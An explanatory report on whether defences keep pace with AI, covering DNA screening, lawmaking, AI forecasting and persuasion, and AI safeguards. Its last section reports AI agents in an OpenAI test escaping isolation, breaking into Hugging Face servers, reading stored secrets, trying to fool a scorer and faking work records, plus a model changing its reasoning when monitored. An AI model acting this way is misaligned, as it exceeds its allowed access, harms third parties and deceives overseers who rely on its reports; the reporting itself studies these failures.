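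Models already do better than that on other tests. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. In one demonstration, an older OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. In the long run, robots could matter more than better advice because they remove the need for manual skill. But the demonstration covered one routine procedure, which is much less than a whole project.

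### What the developers say about their own models

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards because, Hindustan Times reports, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. That is a much weaker claim than saying the models do help such people, and the laboratory trial later that year is compatible with both claims.

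Anthropic went further in June 2026, saying in its safety report for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic sells the model it was assessing, and outsiders can't easily repeat the tests because publishing them in full could help an attacker.

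Hong and colleagues suggest that people who already know the field get more from a model because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. If so, models in 2026 may help a state weapons programme more than a lone beginner. They may also help defenders more than beginners, since most defenders are trained scientists, and far more trained biologists work on medicine than on weapons.

### Checking orders for DNA

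Biologists who want a particular stretch of DNA often order it from a company that makes it to specification. A company that screens orders compares each one with known dangerous sequences and, if something matches, investigates the customer before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening is an attractive way to stop an attack because it doesn't depend on how the customer got the idea, and a novice who has learned the biology from an AI assistant still needs to obtain the DNA.

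Design tools could weaken this check by proposing proteins that work like a known toxin without resembling it. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins had got past the screening software that suppliers use. The software's developers patched it before the results came out, and the improved versions caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. Defenders in biology have rarely responded this quickly, and they could here because this defence is software. The study took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been dangerous.

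The law has moved far more slowly. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed that a dangerous virus need not come from nature. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. DNA suppliers began screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework for federally funded researchers. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

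The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Anyone with federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, and report suspicious ones. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

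The policy takes full effect 25 years after the poliovirus experiment, about as long as governments took to control CFCs. It covers only part of the market, since private laboratories and companies fall outside it. A later president can change it, and NIST's work depends on money that Congress may not provide. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes biologists who gave the policy qualified praise. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, while Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States.

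As Leigh's argument about incentives would predict, voluntary screening puts the suppliers that do it at a disadvantage. A supplier that screens pays for it, delays some orders and gives up some revenue, and it may lose business to a rival that doesn't screen. Gammack, who heads a company that sells synthetic DNA, makes this complaint in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He has a commercial interest in making his competitors screen, but that interest is also why his complaint is credible.

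Congress could extend screening to all gene-synthesis companies. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require them to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A similar bill is before the House, and neither had passed by mid-November. Some industry leaders support a mandate, so industry opposition is not the obvious obstacle. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists leaders of American DNA companies among the signatories.

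Even when companies are willing to comply, someone still has to write the details of the rules. A separate standard, due on 13 October 2026, required DNA suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble something on a list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared.

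Other governments, including Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, are working on similar rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them. This would not affect suppliers that don't depend on the American market.

### Finding an outbreak early

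No screening system will stop a natural disease or an accident with a germ a laboratory already has. The next defence is to notice an outbreak while it is small. If infections double every five days, an outbreak found 15 days earlier will have infected an eighth as many people. Health workers might then be able to trace every contact, so that schools need not close.

AI can help detect an unfamiliar germ from the genetic material in a sample. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* links to a report on Radical Numerics, a company that claims its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. A useful detector also needs a very low rate of false alarms. If a network tests 10,000 samples a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, its staff would have to investigate ten false alarms a day, probably for years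 before a real one. Even with a better model, someone still has to collect the samples and pay for the laboratories.

### A vaccine in two days, and then a year

The COVID vaccines show where the time goes. Moderna's was among the fastest ever made.

| Event | Date | Days since the genome was published |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna settles on a design | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
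| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| American regulators authorise the vaccine | 18 December 2020 | 342 |
| People worldwide have received a billion doses of all COVID vaccines | late April 2021 | about 470 |

Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days before authorisation, so a model that designed it instantly would have saved less than 1 per cent of that time. Distribution was slower still, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

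Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, but it relied on years of earlier research into related coronaviruses, so its example understates what AI could contribute. For a virus that nobody had studied, finding a workable design might take far longer, and AI might then save months. AI could also raise the chance that a candidate works, which would save more time than designing candidates faster, because about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail.

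Drugs designed with AI still have to go through trials. Insilico Medicine began work in 2019 on a treatment for a lung disease, using AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule. In 2025 it published results from a trial with 71 patients. Reaching that stage in six years is quick for a new drug, but six years is far longer than the adaptation buffer.

Governments have started to fund defensive work. Hindustan Times reports that Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that defensive uses of AI deserve at least as much attention as the threat.

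### Whom do the bottlenecks protect?

By November 2026 AI had clearly given both sides better advice and better designs, but there was little evidence that it had changed what either could do outside a computer. People disagree about which side will get past its physical bottlenecks first.

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that the number of steps in an attack protects us. They must all go right in sequence, and AI helps substantially with only some of them. If each of seven steps has a 50 per cent chance of success, the attack has a 0.8 per cent chance of succeeding. The small toll of past attacks is consistent with this.

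The size of the protection depends on which steps an assistant helps with. If it made two of the seven steps certain and left the others alone, the overall chance would rise to 3 per cent. If it made every step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, which is the estimate for a typical task in the laboratory trial, the chance would rise to 8 per cent, about ten times what it was. The trial can't show whether an assistant would help this much at every step, because it left out the steps before and after the laboratory work, and its estimate of 1.4 may be due to chance.

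Those who expect attackers to gain first emphasise how long defences take to deploy. An attacker needs to succeed only once, on a small scale, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people and a screening rule has to bind suppliers who would prefer not to comply. On the timings above, new screening software can be deployed within the adaptation buffer, but a new vaccine or law can't. If a future model removed the attackers' main obstacle, defenders would have to rely mostly on existing defences.

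This is a strong argument for building defences in advance, but it gives less support to the view that attackers must win. Gronvall would put more money into vaccine research and preparing hospitals, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate. Broad defences, such as stockpiled masks and cleaner air in public buildings, can be built without forecasting what AI will make possible. Health services can also test and correct these defences during natural outbreaks, while attackers get much less practice.

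These defences have limits too. Masks work only when people wear them, and air filters do nothing against a disease that spreads through food or insects. The shortages of protective equipment in 2020 did not come from a lack of knowledge that AI could have supplied. A government could order masks and ventilation today without new technology, and have them in place regardless of how the next laboratory trial turns out.

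## Can AI assistants help governments and institutions keep up?

Passing a new law usually takes longer than the adaptation buffer, but AI assistants might change that if they made governments faster. The European Union's AI Act is an example of how slow lawmaking can be, and AI changed a great deal while legislators were working on it.

### From proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission's timeline gives the dates of the later steps.

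| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI apply | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Makers of general-purpose models have their first duties | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing | 6 years 7 months |
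| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems built into products | 7 years 3 months |

The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later and reached 100 million users in two months, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Legislators had to add the missing rules during the negotiations.

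The last two dates in the table were postponed from August 2026 and August 2027, the dates given in Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives a European committee time to publish technical standards, which tell companies how to comply.

The postponement was quick. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that negotiations failed on 29 April 2026 and succeeded on 7 May after nine hours. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the first group of high-risk duties would have begun. European institutions can therefore change a law in eight months when they face a deadline, although they mostly used this change to give companies more time. The same amendment banned AI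 systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, effective about four months after the ban became law. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, warned its members not to mistake the postponement for a general slowdown in enforcement.

AI changed quickly over the same years. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a human expert. According to the United Nations report, this length doubled every 6.6 months at first and has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024. At those rates, it grew about 60-fold between the Commission's proposal and the Act's entry into force, and about 2,000-fold between the proposal and the date the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. If the recent rate continues, it will grow another 11-fold during the 16 months by which legislators postponed the duties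 for stand-alone high-risk systems.

These figures exaggerate how far the law fell behind. METR's tasks come mostly from software and research, and a model that fails half the time is not reliable enough for much real work. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A law also does not go out of date whenever task length doubles. The Act's ban on social scoring applies to a 2026 model exactly as it would have applied to a 2021 model, though rules that depend on what models can do go out of date much faster.

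### What the UN panel found

The United Nations panel, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, has 40 members, mostly scientists. In July 2026 the panel concluded that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, similar to Collingridge's dilemma. It also reports that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance, and that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in the technology. In the United Nations (2026) press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that AI is outpacing "governments' ability to adapt".

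The panel has numbers for the growth of capability. For example, the best score on one difficult mathematics test rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The panel has no comparable numbers for governance, so "faster" is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. The judgement is plausible, given how long the AI Act took. But the panel also says that most of the instruments governments need already exist, and that the open question is how to apply them. AI assistants might relieve a shortage of staff.

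A government has to notice a problem, forecast where it is heading, draft a response, consult the people it affects, decide, and enforce the decision. On noticing problems, the panel cites research in which AI cut the work of screening scientific papers by roughly 60 per cent in some settings. This could help an agency that has to follow research on thousands of chemicals. But officials also learn about problems from companies' accident reports, and an assistant that sorts those reports can't supply the ones companies withhold.

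### Forecasts for a few dollars

The best evidence comes from forecasting. According to Metaculus (2026), a platform where people predict world events, the best human forecasters were still ahead of AI in February 2026. Metaculus projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the platform's earlier contests, AI forecasters trailed the professionals in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by 11 points in the first and 20 in the last.

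AI forecasters caught up quickly after that. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Entrants had to predict, among other things, the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

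Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main complaint is fair. The human scores date from 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, although superforecasters normally do better in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical adjustment to account for the two-year gap, but admits that the adjustment gets less reliable over time.

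Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying prediction-market odds. For some questions, ForecastBench shows each forecaster the current odds from a market where people bet on events. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those odds. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that by 11 August no forecaster on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the odds it was shown. The superforecasters' median hadn't either, so this is not evidence that people have better judgement than the AI systems.

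The Metaculus Cup is a fairer comparison in one respect, because people and AI systems answered the same questions in the same months. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI forecasters are close to the best people on questions whose answers become known within a few months.

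For governments, the price of a forecast may matter more than a slight difference in accuracy. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch can produce one in ten minutes for a few dollars. At $5 each, 2,000 AI forecasts would cost $10,000, so an agency could afford one for every option it was considering.

Choosing between options requires conditional forecasts, though. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary questions ("Will this happen?") from conditional ones ("If we do this, will that happen?"). About a year before that article appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions and found that AI did significantly worse on them.

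Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If governments usually adopt strict safety rules after a technology has become more dangerous, a good forecaster would expect more accidents in countries that adopt the rules, even though the rules prevent accidents. Officials need to know what effect the rules would have, but forecasts of effects are hard to check because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The institute is trying to measure how well forecasters predict effects by using a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position and change one thing.

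AI forecasters are also bad at predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, one of many times they have underestimated its progress. They usually start from how often similar things have happened, which works badly when the pace keeps changing. Toner's strategy of preparing during the adaptation buffer depends on forecasts of AI progress.

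Some governments already hire AI forecasting companies. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British forecasting company, has worked for the British government. It is unknown whether its forecasts improved any decision.

### Writing the law and reading the replies

AI assistants can now draft legislation with little human effort. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. A councillor, Ramiro Rosário, had asked it for a law to stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters, and he revealed the text's origin only after the vote. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to help write laws, which it expected to make lawmaking 70 per cent faster.

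Faster drafting would have done little to speed up the AI Act, because the Commission's proposal was already a complete text and most of the next 39 months went to negotiation. It might have helped more with the technical standards, since the duties for high-risk AI systems had to wait for them. But the experts who write European standards represent companies and countries that have to agree on the wording, so a good first draft would remove only part of the delay.

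AI has also helped officials analyse responses to public consultations. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool sorted the replies into themes, and the government said the results almost matched those of officials who sorted them by hand. The government estimated that officials across the country spend 75,000 days a year on such analysis.

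Helping people agree is harder than summarising what they think. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator, the "Habermas Machine", in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for each group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statement with the broadest predicted support, then revised it after members criticised it.

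The more than 5,000 participants in the experiments preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result is little evidence of how the AI compares with professionals. Because the preference was narrow, the AI's main advantage is that it could serve thousands of groups at once. The AI didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Participants also didn't stand to lose a job or a market if their group agreed, as parties to real negotiations often do.

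### Steps that wait for people

An assistant could have listed the possible compromises on the AI Act amendment within minutes, but the negotiators still had to decide what to give up. According to AI Law Wiki, they exempted machinery from some of the rules after the German chancellor lobbied for it. That choice settled a conflict of interests that more analysis would not have removed. Voters also expect officials they can remove from office to make such choices. Some of the delay is useful too, because people who object to a bill often find mistakes in it.

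Enforcement software can find violations quickly, but it can also multiply mistakes. By 2022, French tax officials had used image recognition on aerial photographs to find more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, partly because a risk-scoring program flagged them, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

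A contested case then goes to court, where each side needs time to study the evidence and reply. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position. Intel appealed, and the EU's highest court ruled in the company's favour in 2024. The Commission's new powers over AI companies could lead to similarly long disputes, although a company may change its behaviour well before a final judgment.

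Treaties can take even longer to enter into force. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and a worldwide network of sensors already monitors for nuclear explosions. The treaty is still not in force because countries including the United States and China have not ratified it. Better drafting or monitoring tools would not bring it into force.

These steps limit how much time assistants can save, much as testing limits how much time a programmer saves by writing code faster. Suppose a law takes 39 months, including nine for analysis, drafting and reading submissions. If assistants did that work ten times faster, the law would take about 31 months. That saving is worthwhile because, if the length of tasks AI can manage doubles every seven months, those tasks would be less than half as long when the law arrived as they would have been after 39 months.

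But AI may also speed up the technology. In the same example, the gain disappears if the doubling time falls from seven months to about five and a half. The UN panel reports a larger fall, from 6.6 months to 4.6. Nobody knows how much of that fall AI assistants caused, but it suggests that faster paperwork alone would not let lawmakers catch up.

### Who would build tools for treaties?

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people who worry about catastrophe should deliberately build protective AI tools instead of waiting for them to appear. These would include forecasting tools, tools that help rivals coordinate, and tools against particular dangers, such as systems that watch for new pathogens.

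Its argument depends on timing. Companies will eventually build most valuable tools, so a deliberate effort might bring one forward by only a few months. But when AI is advancing quickly, a few months could decide whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it counters. Suppose an AI that can design a pathogen is 24 months away and a system that can detect one is 27 months away. Bringing the detector forward by four months would close the three-month gap in which people had no protection. Delaying the dangerous tool could also close the gap, but that may require everyone's agreement, whereas anyone can start building a useful tool without permission.

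Forethought suggests collecting the data that such tools need for training, designing tests that measure their progress, and persuading AI companies to set aside computing power for them. It also recommends working on adoption, since a ministry won't benefit from a forecasting system it doesn't trust.

The coordination tools are the most relevant to bargaining and treaties. An automated negotiator could search through thousands of possible agreements without revealing either side's limits to the other. An AI arms inspector could examine a secret site and report only whether it broke the treaty, so governments could accept inspections without giving away military secrets. The inspected country would have to trust that the inspector wasn't spying, and the other side would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it. Both tools are still proposals, and neither would help when a government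 prefers to have no agreement.

Forecasting has since developed much as Forethought hoped, but largely for commercial reasons. A founder of the forecasting company Preseen told The Straits Times that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers, because they can act fast when they see a chance to make money. Forethought expected deliberate effort to speed up such profitable tools the least. Arms inspection has no comparable customers, so public or charitable money could make a much bigger difference there, although there is also the least evidence that the tools would work in that area.

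Forethought acknowledges that coordination tools could help a small group seize and keep power, and that tools for making threats binding could start a race to extort others. It still proposes that around 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should make protective AI tools a focus. That figure is a judgement about priorities and doesn't come from any trial.

### Submissions that nobody wrote

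Easily produced text can also overwhelm the institutions it was supposed to help. This problem is older than ChatGPT. When the American telecommunications regulator consulted on internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 7.7 million from a single college student.

Those comments were often crude and repetitive. Language models fixed that early on. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) describes how Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to send 1,001 comments to an American consultation on health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments. GPT-2 was far weaker than today's models, but people he asked to pick out the machine-written comments did no better than guessing. Weiss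 then told the government which comments were his.

The United Nations panel calls generated text that imitates broad public agreement "synthetic consensus". Suppose 2,000 people reply to a consultation and 60 per cent support a new safety rule. If an opponent adds 3,000 generated replies against it, apparent support falls to 24 per cent.

Officials can partly defend themselves by judging the arguments and ignoring how many replies make them. A tool like Consult could reduce 5,000 replies to the same few themes as the original 2,000, so the extra replies would add little reading time. But it couldn't identify which concerns real people hold, which is part of the reason officials consult. Checking everyone's identity would help, but it would put off some people who have good reason to stay anonymous. Officials also can't reject everything an AI has written, because assistants help people with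 poor English or little education make a case they could not have made alone.

### Fourteen minutes with a persuader

An AI can also change what real people think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

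| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's position, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The human debaters had a good chance to do well. They chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1.

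The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It answered within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People could hardly tell when the other side was making things up.

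In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the shift caused by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A campaign would therefore have to keep talking to people or reach them just before a vote. The researchers paid participants, but a campaign would have to hold people's attention without paying them.

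Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. But the incentives Leigh described probably favour companies that oppose safety rules. A company that stands to lose billions from a rule has reason to pay for millions of conversations, while each person it would protect has little reason to pay for any. The experiments tested members of the public who had signed up for online studies, so they don't show how well an AI would persuade a minister or regulator, who hears from lobbyists every week and can ask a colleague to check the claims.

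## Are safeguards for AI systems keeping up with the systems?

AI assistants can do harm that neither their users nor their developers wanted, and Yoshua Bengio thinks mitigation isn't keeping up with them. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview from 3 February, he said that "the pace of advances is still much greater" than progress in managing and mitigating the risks. His example was an attack in late 2025 in which a group allegedly backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. He said models had become useful to hackers much faster than anyone had learned to detect and block such use.

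Bengio gave the interview at the launch of the second International AI Safety Report, which he chairs. In the report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more cautious, finding that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations. Users now find it harder to get harmful answers from a model, but they sometimes still succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. Tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from actual use. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report's conclusion that it is "unclear" whether current safeguards will work well enough on more capable systems. That conclusion is based on evidence from before December 2025, so it doesn't take into account the incidents of summer 2026.

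### What would measure it?

Comparing the two paces directly is as hard as comparing A and D, because neither has a natural unit. For AI agents, though, we can write down the expected harm per year:

H = N × p × (1 − c) × L.

Here N is the number of tasks that agents carry out in a year, p is the chance that an agent does something harmful and unauthorised during a task, c is the chance that safeguards stop it in time, and L is the average damage when they don't. Developers can lower p by training models to behave better, and raise c by isolating and monitoring agents. Meanwhile, N rises as people use more agents, and L probably rises as agents become more capable.

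The expected harm from an AI system is N × p × (1 − c) × L, where N is the number of tasks people give it, p is the chance that it misbehaves on a task, c is the share of misbehaviour that safeguards catch, and L is the average harm from each case they miss. Safeguards keep up if this product doesn't rise. A new model that misbehaves half as often as the old one still causes 50 per cent more harm if people give it three times as many tasks and c and L stay the same. No developer seems to publish all four numbers, but there is some evidence about each.

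### Counting incidents

Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Wray, who runs a firm that advises on AI governance, takes this 55 per cent increase as evidence that safeguards are falling behind.

The incident count comes from a database that relies mainly on news reports, so it reflects the failures journalists noticed. It can rise because AI does more harm, more people use AI, or editors become more interested in it. By OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT grew from about 300 million weekly users in December 2024 to 800 million in October 2025, so incidents per user may well have fallen. The count also gives a fake video the same weight as a fatal accident and leaves out incidents inside companies that are never disclosed.

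In 2026 several of the most serious incidents began inside AI companies. In September OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. These included models concealing mistakes, looking for credentials they had no permission to use and uploading files to the public internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their models broke into real systems during pre-release tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

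These cases show that p is above zero and c is below one. They don't establish a rate, which also depends on the total number of tasks. 44 incidents would be far more worrying in ten thousand tasks than in a billion.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents caused the best-documented incident in July 2026. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an AI can exploit flaws in software. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

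The agents found ways around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, counts about 1,200 agents that used an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials.

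Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The rest come from Axios and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet |
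| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | The security team starts repairs, which also wipe the board |
| 8 July | Tests resume, and agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
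| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had found a way to cheat that produced the right answer to any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject these answers, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, and the attack gained the agents nothing.

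Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part. Before the incident, OpenAI models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

METR also found that the agents together achieved things none could have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, though only in small tests. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, adds in a summary that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

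The investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. Their remit did not include judging whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, although they describe those agents as often unreliable.

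OpenAI didn't understand what its agents had done until 69 days after the first message. Its tools had raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, so c was low partly because staff didn't recognise what they were seeing. This is partly encouraging, since a company can improve its response to alerts without a scientific breakthrough. But OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, which probably raised p.

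Other companies may have similar weaknesses. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that AI companies have often not put safeguards on the models they use internally. If so, looking only at public products would overstate how well AI systems are safeguarded.

### Better behaved but harder to monitor

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, behaved much better in the company's own tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the share of misaligned outcomes on one test of computer use fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with Astra. If that result carried over to ordinary use, p would have fallen by a factor of about 5.5, and total harm would fall unless N × L rose by at least that factor.

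But OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor in tests of its ability to evade oversight. Models like Astra write out steps before they act, and developers read these steps, usually with the help of another model, to catch harmful plans early. In the tests, Astra began to detect when it was being monitored and changed its explanations in response. OpenAI says the model still struggles to hide its reasoning during complex tasks, where monitoring matters most.

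The number of misaligned actions that go undetected falls as models behave better and rises as monitoring gets worse. If a monitor caught 90 per cent of the older model's misaligned actions, 188 of every 1,000 tasks would go wrong and the monitor would miss about 19 of them.

| Share of the new model's misaligned actions that the monitor catches | Misaligned actions that get through, per 1,000 tasks |
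|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 60% | 14 |
| 45% | 19 |
| 30% | 24 |

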